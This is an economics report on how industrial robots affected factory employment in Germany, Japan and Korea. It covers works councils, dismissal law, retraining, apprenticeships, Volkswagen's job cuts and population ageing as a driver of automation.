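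Likewise, one country can increase its exports faster than its imports, but all countries together can't, because one country's exports are another's imports. The advantage also shrinks as a firm automates more. With the same costs and an ε of 5, automating further reduces the firm's employment once machines do more than about 64% of the tasks.

### Germany since 2019

Germany's recent experience partly tests the export explanation, because its exporters ran into trouble while its works councils, unions and dismissal laws stayed in place. Manufacturing employment fell by 177,000 in 2025, to 6.5 million, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Employment in the manufacturing sector fell by 177,000* (2026). Other sectors added only about 69,000 jobs, so total employment fell by 108,000. Car makers and their suppliers lost 52,000 jobs, machinery makers 28,000 and metal producers 24,000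 (The Star, *German manufacturing sheds 177,000 jobs in 2025*, 2026).

German industrial companies with at least 50 employees lost 124,000 jobs in 2025, according to the consultancy EY (The Brussels Times, *German industry lost more than 120,000 jobs last year*). They have lost about 266,000 jobs, or 5%, since 2019 (Energetski portal). At the end of June 2026, the car industry had 691,500 employees, 5.8% fewer than a year earlier and the fewest since 2005 (Clean Energy Wire, *German car industry sheds 42,300 jobs in a year amid Chinese competition*). Manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 2.7% (newmobility.news, *Germany's car industry hits 21-year job low after losing 42,300 workers*, 2026).

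None of these sources says how much of the loss is due to each cause, but the figures give some clues.

Energy costs probably explain less of the job loss than their prominence suggests. Gas and electricity prices soared in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but about 127,000 of the roughly 149,000 manufacturing jobs lost between March 2022 and March 2026 were lost in the final year, according to official data in thorstenhild's newsletter, *Germany's Manufacturing Sector*. The chemical and pharmaceutical industries together lost only about 2,000 jobs in 2025, although the chemical industry is one of the heaviest users of energy. High energy costs could still have discouraged investment and led to job losses after a delay.

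Weak demand and foreign competition fit the figures better. Industrial revenue fell by nearly 5% between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the largest losses were in cars, where Chinese companies sell cheaper electric models in Germany and in its export markets. Daily Sabah's *German industry shed almost 250,000 jobs since 2019* also mentions US tariffs and the cost of switching to electric cars. The switch also reduces work because an electric motor has far fewer parts than a petrol engine.

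Automation in German factories is unlikely to be the main cause of the recent job losses. If robots had replaced workers quickly, revenue per worker should have risen sharply. In 2025, revenue at the companies EY studied fell by 1.1% and employment by 2.3%, so revenue per worker rose by only about 1%, before adjusting for inflation. German purchases of new robots also fell that year. Robots in China may have done more damage to German employment, since Chinese factories had about two million of them by 2024 and some of those factories compete directly with German ones. If so, German workers would now be losing jobs the way the export explanation says foreign workers once did. But Chinese companies also have cheap batteries, large factories and state support, and we can't separate the effects of these advantages from those of robots using the German figures.

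The jobs disappeared in a similar way to those in the earlier robot studies. Employers mostly left vacancies unfilled and hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, according to a German Economic Institute study that Maria Martinez reported on for Reuters in June 2026. EY expects graduates and young engineers to find fewer openings.

### Weighing the two explanations

The German case suggests that institutions can't keep factory employment up for long when orders fall. They may still have slowed the losses or reduced the number of dismissals.

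The export explanation is weakest for Japan. Exports were only about a tenth of Japan's GDP in the 1990s, and Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots raised sales within Japan but not exports. Some of those domestic sales may have depended on exports, because a supplier's sale of parts to Toyota counts as domestic even if the finished car is exported.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether exports from Germany, Japan and Korea could explain the job losses they had attributed to robots in the United States. Adjusting for these exports hardly changed their estimates. This shows that the exports did not cause the losses in regions exposed to robots, but it doesn't show how many American jobs the exports eliminated.

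The German-American difference outside factories does not settle whether exports or institutions mattered more, either. Exporters with foreign income can pay for more IT and security services, which fits the German gains in business services. But German workers also mostly kept their jobs, so they could keep spending in local shops, which fits an explanation based on institutions.

Few studies examine both explanations at once. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) does so for 16 European countries from 2000 to 2017, adjusting for exports. It estimates that robots raised employment by 1% to 2% of the working-age population between 2004 and 2017, mainly because fewer people lost their jobs. Exports therefore can't be the whole explanation in Europe, although the study measures them only for broad sectors and can't separate cars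 from food.

Bachmann and colleagues found that labour costs explained much of the difference between countries. Robots helped most where labour costs were low or average, and Germany is among the expensive countries. Their evidence on institutions is only suggestive. The effect of robots on job losses was larger in countries with high union coverage and in countries with weak dismissal protection, so stronger protection did not consistently go with a larger or smaller effect.

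The two explanations can also support each other. If a union accepts modest pay rises in return for job guarantees, the company's costs stay low and it can export more. Within Germany, plants in exposed regions kept more of their workers where unions were stronger. But union membership tends to be high around big car plants, which are also among the biggest exporters, so comparing regions doesn't fully separate the effect of unions from that of exports either.

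## Did works councils and unions protect workers from robots?

German law gives works councils a say in who stays, who changes jobs and who earns less. Councils could not keep factories fully staffed once orders fell, but plants buying their first robots are usually healthier and often growing, so their managers have more choice in these decisions. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) compared plants with and without councils and found that councils helped existing production workers keep their jobs and the most replaceable ones keep their pay. The study can't fully rule out that plants with councils would have treated their workers better anyway.

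### What a works council can do

In Germany, the employees of a plant elect its works council, normally for four years. The council represents all of them, whether or not they belong to a union. Unions negotiate wages, mostly for a whole industry within a region. In larger companies, employees also elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the top managers. Employees elect a third of the board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000, according to the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. "Co-determination" covers both works councils and board seats.

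A council's powers come from the Works Constitution Act of 1952 and depend on the subject:

| Subject | What the council can do |
|---|---|
| New technology | The employer must inform and consult it |
| Hiring and transfers within the plant | It can refuse, and only a labour court can overrule it |
| Dismissals | The employer must hear it first, and if it objects, a worker who sues can usually stay in the job until the court decides |
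| Working hours, monitoring of staff, performance pay | The employer needs its agreement |
| Wages | It cannot bargain over them, but it can contest a worker's pay group |

A pay group is a grade in the wage agreement between the union and the employers. If a robot takes over the skilled part of a job, the employer may want to move the worker to a lower grade, and the council can fight that. The council can also use its stronger rights to bargain over matters where its rights are weaker. For example, a company that wants its new robots to run at weekends needs the council to agree to the shifts, and the council may ask in return for a promise that nobody will lose their job.

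In September 2026, employers called for limits on works councils' role when companies are in crisis or restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the idea.

Employees of any plant with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, but they don't have to. WSI (2026), a research institute of the Hans Böckler Foundation, notes that someone has to organise the election and that some employers obstruct it. Plants with councils employed 41% of workers in 2015. *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) puts the share at 49% in 1996 and 37% in 2024, counting private-sector plants with five or more employees. Only 7% of these plants had a council in 2024, but they included most of the large ones.

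Works council coverage is therefore high in the industries that use robots and low in most others. In 2024, 70% of employees in the industry group that includes cars and machinery worked in plants with a council, compared with 39% in information and communication, 17% in retail and 9% in hotels and restaurants. Among plants that already had robots in 2014, 52% had a council, compared with 24% of manufacturing plants that had no robots by 2018.

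### Workers in plants that bought their first robots

Findeisen and colleagues linked social security records to the plant survey that Deng and colleagues used, and looked at plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years. The two-year requirement excluded anyone hired to run the new robots.

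Findeisen and colleagues then paired each of these workers with a similar one in a plant that had never used robots. The two had to match on sex, industry, type of occupation, whether they were German or foreign, whether they worked full-time or part-time, and whether their plant had a works council. They also had to be close in pay, experience and plant size. This left 17,721 workers in 718 plants, whom the researchers tracked from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

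The estimate for councils is a difference between two differences:

council effect = (robot plants − matched plants, with councils) − (robot plants − matched plants, without councils)

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of workers in robot plants with councils are still there after three years, compared with 86% of matched workers in plants without robots. Where there is no council, the share is 88% for both groups. Robots are then associated with 4 percentage points more retention in plants with councils and no difference in plants without them, so the council effect is 4 points. A boom that accompanies new robots cancels out if it raises retention equally in both kinds of plant.

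Robots are estimated to have raised retention by about 4 percentage points at plants with a works council. That is fairly large, since only about 12% of all the workers studied had left their plant after three years. Robots did not raise retention at plants without a council. Workers' chance of having a job anywhere fell by up to 1 percentage point at those plants and did not change at plants with a council. These figures use a loose test that counts anyone who worked at least one day in a year as employed. Measured in days, the higher retention amounts to about 15 more days a year at the original plant.

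For the typical production worker, robots hardly changed the chance of staying in a plant without a works council, while in a plant with one, the chance was better than in a similar plant without robots. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a press release from the institute where Schlenker works, overstates this result by describing robots as often leading to job cuts that councils prevent.

Older workers did lose jobs to robots. Councils raised retention about equally for workers under and over 55, but the younger ones who left soon found work elsewhere. Among workers aged 55 to 60 in plants without councils, robots lowered the chance of having any job after three years by around 3 percentage points. Councils reduced this loss by about 2 points, which is a lot given that only about 2.5% of these older workers were normally without a job by then.

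Councils had no effect on the average production worker's pay, but they did affect pay in simple manual jobs, whose tasks robots can do most easily. Relative to their matches, workers in these jobs earned about 3.5% more in plants with councils than they would have without them. Their pay fell in plants without councils and stayed about level in plants with them. One would expect this, since councils can contest a move to a lower grade but can't negotiate a raise. The wage estimates cover only people who stayed at their plant, so they miss anyone who took a pay cut by moving to a new employer.

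### Where the protection stopped

Councils made a difference only where employers could easily replace workers. Findeisen and colleagues measured labour market tightness, the number of vacancies relative to job seekers, for each plant's mix of occupations in its region. In the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy, councils clearly raised retention during automation. In the other plants, workers were about as likely to stay whether or not there was a council. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers split the plants into two halves by tightness.

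This is probably because managers already want to keep machine operators who are hard to replace, so a works council adds little protection. The council matters when a manager could dismiss an operator and hire someone younger the next week.

In a shorter version of their paper for EconPol Forum, Findeisen and colleagues report that works councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production when robots arrived. This group includes office staff and managers, and Dauth and colleagues found that managers were among the few who may have gained from robots. A council can therefore make the results of automation more equal partly by limiting the gains of those who benefit. The discussion paper found no council effect on pay for the workforce as a whole, but about three quarters of the workers in these plants were in production, so a smaller gain for the rest could easily disappear in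 the average.

### Better robots and more training

A council can also discourage a company from buying "so-so" robots, which save it little money. Suppose a robot would save a company 20,000 euros over its life, but the council would make the company spend 30,000 euros on retraining or severance pay. The company will not buy that robot, but it will still buy one that saves 100,000 euros. Plants with councils should therefore end up with fewer robots but more productive ones.

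The evidence supports only the second half of that prediction. Works councils did not affect whether a plant adopted robots. Among 187 first-time adopters, plants with councils had as many robots per worker as plants without them, but the share of their robots behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are typically large, fast machines, while cheaper ones often work alongside people. Findeisen and colleagues treat the fence as a sign of quality, but it may also reflect the kind of work a plant does.

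The study also compared training and productivity between first-time robot adopters with and without works councils, adjusting for industry, size, age and the share of highly qualified staff. The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors.

| Lead of plants with councils | Before robots | During adoption | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in training, points | 5 (−7 to 17) | 15 (4 to 25) | 7 (−4 to 18) |
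| Value added per worker | 12% (−17% to 52%) | 16% (−5% to 42%) | 30% (9% to 55%) |

The lead in training at plants with works councils roughly tripled while robots were being installed, then returned to about its old level. Their productivity lead also grew and was still there afterwards. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the growth in either lead could be due to chance. Because average value added per worker across all these plants did not rise after adoption, the wider productivity gap suggests that plants without councils fell behind at least as much as plants with councils pulled ahead. Findeisen and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, not as effects of councils.

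### Do councils slow down automation?

Once a company has bought a machine that it can't easily resell, workers with enough power can demand a share of the profits. Economists call this "hold-up". A company that expects it may not buy the machine, so works councils might have protected jobs partly by keeping robots out.

The best test comes from a 1994 reform of worker representation on company boards. Until then, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform abolished this duty for companies founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for most older ones. Companies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise be similar. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared them in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) and found that those with worker representatives invested more but did not pay higher wages. Hold-up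 theory predicts that they would invest less.

Works councils have more influence over daily work than board members do, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found that plants with councils had somewhat less digital technology than similar plants without them, except in plants with many physically demanding jobs, where councils seemed to encourage it. This makes sense, because a machine that lifts heavy parts spares workers' backs, while software that tracks their work may not help them.

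In a company survey by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, Schneider, Stettes and Vogel found no significant link between having a works council and being highly digitalised. A little over 10% of highly digitalised companies had a council, compared with 9.7% of less advanced ones. In 2018, more than 90% of managements either agreed with their council from the start or eventually reached a joint solution.

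*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a 2019 survey to study more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. It found that workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and more likely to use software for analysing data.

Belloc and colleagues found little sign that companies buy robots to get rid of difficult workers. Representatives' influence over training, working hours and the organisation of work explained the link between worker representation and robot use, while past strikes and influence over dismissals did not. The link was strongest where employers and unions set wages centrally, so higher pay won by local representatives is unlikely to be the reason.

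Belloc and colleagues say that their results do not show causation. As an instrument for employee representation, they used whether a wage agreement above company level covered the workplace. But such agreements can also raise wages directly, and higher wages make robots more attractive, so the instrument doesn't isolate the effect of representation. Their results still make it unlikely that representation generally keeps robots out.

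### Did the councils cause the difference?

Works councils are not assigned at random. Employees have to want one, and a manager who dislikes sharing decisions may obstruct the election and may also be quicker to cut jobs. A council could therefore be partly a sign of a cooperative company, whose workers might have kept their jobs without it. Plants with councils are also larger, more productive and better paying on average.

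Matching deals with only part of this. It makes workers in robot plants comparable to workers in other plants with the same council status, but the final step still compares plants with councils to plants without them. Findeisen and colleagues allowed for different trends in larger plants, and the retention effect stayed about the same. When they allowed for new buildings or computer systems bought in the same year, the effect took longer to appear and was larger but less certain.

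The study's estimates are also probably a good deal less certain than it reports. The reported ranges treat each matched pair of workers as separate evidence, although the same events affect everyone in a plant. If a hundred people leave because their plant closes a production line, the calculation counts them as a hundred independent cases. The survey includes only 215 plants that bought their first robots in these years, and a little over half of them had no council.

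A study summarised in the University of Bonn's *Works councils* (2025) gives more convincing evidence that councils affect dismissals. It used the retirement of representatives, which changes a council's membership for reasons largely unrelated to how the plant is doing. Electing blue-collar representatives reduced involuntary departures but had no effect on the wages of the people they represented, which is the same pattern of safer jobs without higher pay. But the study compares councils with different members, so it doesn't show what happens in a plant with no council.

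Broader research on co-determination finds smaller effects. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed the evidence and found that the effects on workers and firms were mostly zero or slightly positive. They also found no effect on the national economy in countries that had changed their co-determination laws since the 1960s. One of their explanations is that these laws give workers little real authority. They wrote that the effects of works councils "remain an open research question", for lack of anything close to a random experiment.

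Simple comparisons of companies with and without worker representatives on the board can be badly misleading. Scarpino's *Economic Democracy at Work* found that German companies with such representatives in 2023 and 2024 paid a larger share of their value added to labour than those without. The comparison of companies founded around August 1994 found instead that the share going to capital rose with board representation. Larger companies must have worker representatives on the board and smaller ones need not, so Scarpino's comparison partly reflects company size.

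The small average effects and the 4-point gain in retention can both be right. In an ordinary year, a council's right to contest dismissals and transfers may hardly matter, because few people face either. When a firm installs robots, managers reorganise many jobs at once, and the council can use all its rights together.

### Regions with strong unions

Unions may have protected workers in a similar way over a longer period. Dauth and colleagues found that employers retained more of their incumbent workers in regions with strong unions, and that robots displaced manufacturing jobs mainly where unions were weak.

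Unions and works councils often act together. From the mid-1990s, German unions increasingly let individual companies depart from the industry wage agreement. These deals typically held down pay or extended hours in return for keeping jobs, and works councils helped negotiate the details. Christian Dustmann and colleagues argued in 2014 that this flexibility did much to reduce German unemployment after 2005. Workers gained job security but earned less than they otherwise would have, so counting only the jobs saved overstates the arrangement's benefits.

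The regional split is weaker evidence than the plant study. Dauth and colleagues say only that it "hints" at a role for institutions. Their national estimate of manufacturing job losses was already uncertain, and dividing the counties into groups leaves less data for each. Exports from the big car plants may also explain part of the split.

Unions have also weakened since the years Dauth and colleagues studied. In 2023, only 14.8% of German employees belonged to a union, according to the German Economic Institute (IW, 2026). Industry wage agreements covered 41% of employees in 2024, down from 67% in 1996, according to Hohendanner and Kohaut.

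### People without a vote

Plants with works councils grew no faster or slower than other plants after buying robots, but they hired significantly fewer people around that time because fewer of their workers left.

The average worker in the study's robot plants worked at a plant with about 450 employees, about 340 of them in production. If a works council keeps an extra 4% of those production workers, the plant has roughly 14 fewer openings over three years. The actual number is probably somewhat lower, because the 4-point estimate covers only workers with at least two years at the plant.

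Councils may therefore have added to the losses among entrants, who bore over half of the decline in manufacturing jobs that Dauth and colleagues attributed to robots. A school-leaver who would have applied for one of those 14 jobs cannot vote in the council election. Subcontractors' employees in the same building also cannot, because they can vote only at their own employer.

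## Why were workers retrained rather than dismissed?

Works councils raised retention mainly where employers could easily replace workers. Elsewhere, companies that bought robots kept their production workers anyway, which suggests that keeping them was often cheaper. Dismissal law, training systems and company customs all affect whether it is cheaper, and they differ considerably between Germany, Japan and Korea.

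### The firm's calculation

When a robot takes over a welder's tasks, the company can dismiss the welder and hire a technician, or it can retrain the welder for another job. Dismissal costs severance pay, perhaps a court case, and the search for a successor. Retraining costs course fees and lost working hours. The company recovers either cost over the years that the person then stays, so it will retrain if:

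retraining cost ÷ years the worker will stay < (dismissal cost + hiring cost) ÷ years a recruit will stay

In a hypothetical company, retraining a welder costs 20,000 euros, dismissing one costs 30,000, and hiring a replacement who will stay for 20 years costs 10,000. Replacing a welder therefore costs 40,000 euros, or 2,000 for each year the recruit stays. Retraining costs 1,000 a year for a 40-year-old who will stay for 20 years, but 4,000 a year for a 60-year-old who will stay for five. The company retrains the younger welder and pays the older one to leave. If dismissal were free, replacement would cost only 500 a year and both would lose their jobs.

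The example assumes that a retrained worker is as productive and as well paid as a recruit. If the recruit were worth 1,500 euros a year more to the firm, it would be cheaper to dismiss the 40-year-old too. Seniority pay also favours dismissal, because it raises a long-serving worker's wage above a recruit's.

Companies can also shrink their workforce by not replacing workers who retire or resign. If 4% leave each year, a plant with 1,000 workers will shrink to about 780 in six years without dismissing anyone. Robots in Germany rarely required faster cuts. The early estimate by Dauth and colleagues of 275,000 factory jobs lost over twenty years comes to about 14,000 a year, or roughly 0.2% of the manufacturing workforce.

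### What German law adds to the cost

Germany's dismissal protection law covers people who have worked for more than six months in a workplace with more than ten employees. To dismiss a worker whose job it has cut, an employer must show that it has no vacancy the worker could fill, even after reasonable retraining. If several people do similar work, the employer must consider their age, length of service, dependants and any disability when choosing whom to dismiss. The employer can exempt people whose skills it particularly needs, but it can't simply keep the youngest. Workers who sue often settle for about half a month's pay per year of service.

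When orders fall temporarily, a company can put its workers on short-time work. It cuts their hours, and the employment agency replaces 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for parents. This spares the company the cost of dismissing people and rehiring them a year later. An average of 2.94 million people were on short-time work in 2020, up from 145,000 the year before, and total employment fell by only 1.1% although output fell by 4.6%.

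Germany's short-time pay can't save a job that a robot has taken over for good. When cuts are permanent, workers can move to a "transfer company" for up to a year and receive a form of short-time pay while they retrain or look for work. Japan and Korea also subsidise companies that keep staff through a slump.

### How many workers moved to better jobs

The most direct evidence on retraining comes from *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023), which linked a survey of West German firms to their employees' work histories between 1993 and 2010. It counted reorganisations, such as introducing teamwork or merging departments, rather than robots. Reorganisations tend to accompany new technology, and firms that reorganised heavily spent more than twice as much on IT per employee as firms that did not reorganise.

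The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of one more reorganisation on people who previously held routine jobs, such as operating machinery. Abstract occupations include planning, research and management, and manual ones include driving, guarding and serving customers.

| Share of workers | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| In an abstract occupation | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| In a manual occupation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
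| Still in a routine occupation | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| Employed at all | −0.03 | −0.15 |

Employment did not change significantly, and earnings did not fall significantly either. Battisti and colleagues conclude that reorganisation did not harm routine workers on average, because firms helped them move up. The three-year figures support this, since three quarters of the extra moves into abstract jobs were within the same firm. The six-year figures are less reassuring, because almost as many extra workers had moved down into manual jobs as up into abstract ones, and most of those who moved up had changed employer.

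The effects are also small. Only 2.9% of routine workers moved into an abstract occupation within three years, and one more reorganisation led about one more worker in 670 to make that move. Most stayed in routine work. Training increased least among the most replaceable workers. Each reorganisation raised the share of staff in training by 3.0 percentage points among university graduates, but by only 0.8 points among people with no vocational qualification.

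Firms that already trained apprentices moved more of their routine workers into abstract jobs when they reorganised. Reorganisation led to no extra moves at the quarter of firms without apprentices. Where apprentices made up 11% of staff, it raised the share of routine workers making this move by 0.5 percentage points. The extra moves also occurred only in firms that recognised a union, which the study measures by membership in an employers' association. Such firms may differ from others in many ways, but the pattern fits the finding that plants with works councils trained more people while installing robots.

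Workers aged 55 and over did much worse. Each reorganisation lowered their chance of having a job three years later by about 1.3 percentage points, and most of those who left never returned. The loss was as large for graduates and people in abstract jobs as for routine workers. The calculation above predicts that older workers would do worse, because a company has little time to recover the cost of retraining them. Some may have left willingly, since Germany subsidised early exit for much of this period.

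### Apprenticeship and new machines

About two thirds of German workers have trained as apprentices. Apprentices spend three to three and a half years working in a company and attending a vocational school, then take an exam that outside bodies set and grade. More than 300 occupations each have a legally binding training regulation that specifies the length of training, the skills every apprentice must learn and the exam requirements (iMOVE, *How training regulations are developed*).

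When technology changes, German employers' associations, unions and the federal and state governments negotiate new training regulations for an occupation, with the federal institute BIBB moderating. The responsible ministry then issues them as law. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, reports that seven updated occupations took effect in autumn 2025. Eleven others, including bank clerks and IT occupations, took effect in August 2020. The need for agreement can slow a revision, but it also means companies accept the result.

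The 1987 revision of the apprenticeship rules for machinists shows what such changes do for workers who trained under the old rules. Until then, apprentices learned to drill, turn or mill metal on one kind of manual machine. Computer numerical control (CNC) machines combined these processes and ran on programs that the operator had to write and correct. They are not industrial robots, but they too made an established skill less valuable. The new regulation required at least eight weeks of CNC programming and 26 weeks on non-manual machines, and apprentices had to make a part on a CNC machine in the final exam.

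Companies could keep using the old training rules for a transition period. The share of new apprentices trained under the new rules rose from 45% in 1987 to 89% in 1988 and practically 100% in 1989. Many small firms had no CNC machine to spare for teaching, so the government subsidised training, and some firms sent apprentices to specialised centres.

*The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) followed 9,075 machinists until 2010. They had finished their apprenticeships between 1984 and 1989, just too early to be trained on computer-controlled (CNC) machines. The first apprentices with that training graduated in 1991. The study compared the older machinists with 10,846 mechanics who had trained in the same firms in the same years but assembled parts and did not use CNC machines.

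The machinists lost about 70% of one year's pay in total, or roughly 3% a year. Few were unemployed for long. They missed promotions, moved to other occupations and in some cases took low-paid service jobs, though most stayed in metalworking. Many were still in their twenties when the new graduates arrived, so old age does not explain the loss. Janssen and Mohrenweiser attribute it to competition from the graduates. However, the spread of CNC machines could have hurt the machinists even without the reform, and the two causes are hard to separate by comparing the machinists with mechanics who never used the machines.

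Apprenticeship makes retraining cheaper by giving companies instructors and workshops, but it also makes replacing workers cheaper by supplying recruits with the newest skills. German firms valued those skills. In the 1990s, 66% of them programmed their CNC machines in-house, compared with about 8% of French or British firms.

Dauth and colleagues found that young people in robot-exposed counties shifted from apprenticeships to university, which suggests that vocational training is a weaker protection than it looks. Part of the reason for the shift may be that plants that hire less also offer fewer training places. If so, these plants may later find it harder to retrain adults too.

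Vocational skills may also become outdated sooner than general ones. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) compares employment rates by age in eleven countries. People with vocational education were more likely than those with general education to have a job when young, but the advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, including Germany. Much of the evidence compares people of different ages at one point in time, so part of the gap may reflect differences between generations.

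Some skills become outdated more slowly than others, however. Grollmann (2026), a professor of vocational education, says the occupation of industrial mechanic in Germany has added digital skills to a stable mechanical core. A mechanic who trained in 1985 would therefore need to learn the digital skills but not retrain from scratch.

### Transfers in Japan, job security for some in Korea

Japanese companies rely less on formal qualifications and more on moving workers between jobs. Regular employees of large firms traditionally join after school or university and stay until retirement. Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, reports that regular staff at Toyota have lifetime employment in practice, though not by contract, and receive training throughout their careers so that they can move up to more skilled positions. A machine that eliminates a job therefore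 doesn't threaten the worker's employment or rank.

The courts support this arrangement. A dismissal without reasonable grounds is invalid, and a company that wants to cut staff for economic reasons must first try other measures, such as reducing overtime, stopping recruitment or transferring people. In return, the courts give companies wide freedom to decide what regular employees do and where they work, so a welder usually has no contractual right to remain a welder. Regular job rotation also makes retraining cheaper, because someone who has already done four jobs in a plant has less to learn for a fifth.

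If the company has no suitable job, it may send the worker to a subsidiary or supplier. Under *shukkō*, the worker remains an employee of the original company, which often makes up any difference in pay. Under *tenseki*, the worker changes employer permanently. Steelmakers used such transfers on a large scale when they cut capacity in the 1980s. The large firm avoids dismissals, but the smaller one may have to accept people it didn't choose, leaving fewer openings for others.

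Korean law also requires a good reason for dismissal, and companies must consult workers' representatives 50 days before economic layoffs. But much of this protection doesn't apply to workplaces with fewer than five employees, and it works best where a strong union can enforce it. Hyundai Motor planned more than 1,500 dismissals in 1998. After a strike of over a month, it dismissed 277 people, many of them women who worked in its canteens. A company that expects such a strike has good reason to retrain workers or cut subcontractors instead.

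The average Korean employee has been with the same employer for about six years, compared with about ten in Germany and twelve in Japan. The robot studies don't show how many people Japanese or Korean employers retrained or transferred.

### Car workers in three countries

*Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry* (Krzywdzinski, 2020) uses official statistics to compare the workforces of the German, Japanese and American car industries.

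| Share of car industry employment | Germany | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers, late 1990s | about 70% | over 70% | about 80% |
| Production workers, latest year | 60% (2018) | 67% (2015) | about 80% (2018) |
| Engineers, early 2000s | 12% | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| Engineers, latest year | 18% (2018) | over 11% (2015) | 6–7% (2018) |

The countries define engineers differently, so changes over time are more informative than absolute numbers. The number of German production workers stayed at around 500,000, while that of engineers and technicians roughly doubled to 160,000. Krzywdzinski links this to a long-standing German preference for skilled staff and advanced machinery. American car makers, by contrast, invested little in training and kept narrow job descriptions.

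These figures don't show that welders became engineers, because a company can also change its mix of staff by recruiting graduates, and German suppliers moved assembly work to eastern Europe. US figures omit many engineers because Ford and General Motors develop most of their passenger cars abroad, and foreign car makers with American plants design their cars in their home countries.

At Volkswagen's main plant in Wolfsburg, according to Jürgens, the share of body-shop workers who worked on the car by hand fell from 35% to 20% between 1978 and 2015, while the share who worked with machines rose from 39% to 67%. In 1978 most of the machine workers only fed in parts. By 2015 about two thirds had more demanding jobs, such as monitoring or maintenance. The works council had pressed for semi-skilled workers to get some of these jobs. The 2015 figures cover only the area that built the Golf, so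 the comparison is approximate. In final assembly, about 70% still did manual work in both years.

### Cutting jobs without dismissals

Retraining works only if the company has other jobs to offer. Battisti and colleagues mention Volkswagen's Zwickau plant, which promised to retrain its workforce when it switched to electric cars, and Bosch, which planned to spend about 2 billion euros on retraining. Both later ran short of work. Starting in 2023, Volkswagen let several hundred fixed-term contracts at Zwickau expire, and in September 2025 Bosch announced 13,000 further job cuts, most of them in Germany.

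Volkswagen's December 2024 agreement with the union IG Metall shows how large German companies cut jobs when retraining isn't enough. The company will cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 without compulsory redundancies. Volkswagen had cancelled its thirty-year-old job guarantee that September, and the agreement restored the guarantee until the end of 2030. In return, workers gave up pay rises and some bonuses.

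The cuts rely on people who retire, accept severance or enter partial retirement, under which older employees typically stop work a few years early on reduced pay. By mid-2025 about 20,000 employees had agreed to leave. Ordinary departures would probably have been too slow, because the company has to cut more than a quarter of its German workforce in six years.

The guarantee covers Volkswagen's permanent staff, but not agency workers or employees of suppliers that lose orders as the plants produce fewer cars. The agreement also cuts new apprenticeships from 1,400 to 600 a year starting in 2026, which means about 4,000 fewer training places by 2030.

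## How much did ageing and labour shortages matter?

Volkswagen can plan to cut a quarter of its German jobs without dismissals partly because many of its workers are close to retirement. Ageing may also explain why factories bought robots. When many production workers retire and few young people replace them, employers struggle to fill jobs and wages rise, so robots become worth buying. If this is right, robots in Germany, Japan and Korea mostly replaced people who had retired, and few workers lost their jobs to them. There is good evidence that ageing countries bought more robots, but much less evidence that ageing prevented harm to workers.

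### Ageing countries bought more robots

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) starts from a model in which people up to their mid-fifties do the manual production work and older people do service and support work. If the younger group shrinks relative to the older one, its wage rises, so machines become cheaper than workers for more tasks and engineers have more reason to develop new machines. The division by age is crude, but in American census data the share of workers in blue-collar jobs drops sharply after about age 50 to 55.

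They measured ageing as the change in the number of people over 55 per 100 people aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, using a United Nations forecast for 2025. They used a forecast because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think ahead. This ratio rises by 51 per 100 in Germany and by 28 per 100 in the United States.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then compared ageing with the growth in robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. An increase of ten older people per 100 younger ones was associated with about 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 2.5. The average country added about three robots per 1,000 workers. Ageing alone accounted for 35% of the differences between countries, although the paper's introduction also gives the share as "close to a half". If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot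 adoption between them would have been about half as large.

This comparison leaves out Japan because, until 2000, the IFR counted simpler machines there as robots. The figures on robot exports include Japan, and in them ageing accounts for about half of the differences between countries.

Robots could also affect ageing, because young people move to countries with good factory jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, and the result hardly changed. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot purchases after 1993. Ageing countries also imported no more computers, vending machines or farm machinery than others, so they were not simply buying more equipment of every kind.

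Robot use was also higher where unions and dismissal protection were strong, presumably because both make labour more expensive. The effect of ageing remained after controlling for them. The institutions credited with protecting German workers may therefore also have given employers a reason to automate.

The pattern across industries also fits the explanation. In chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on workers under 56, having ten more older people per 100 younger ones was associated with 0.25 more robot installations a year per 1,000 workers. In textiles, which rely on them much less, the figure was 0.05. Ageing also had a larger effect in industries where robots can do more of the work.

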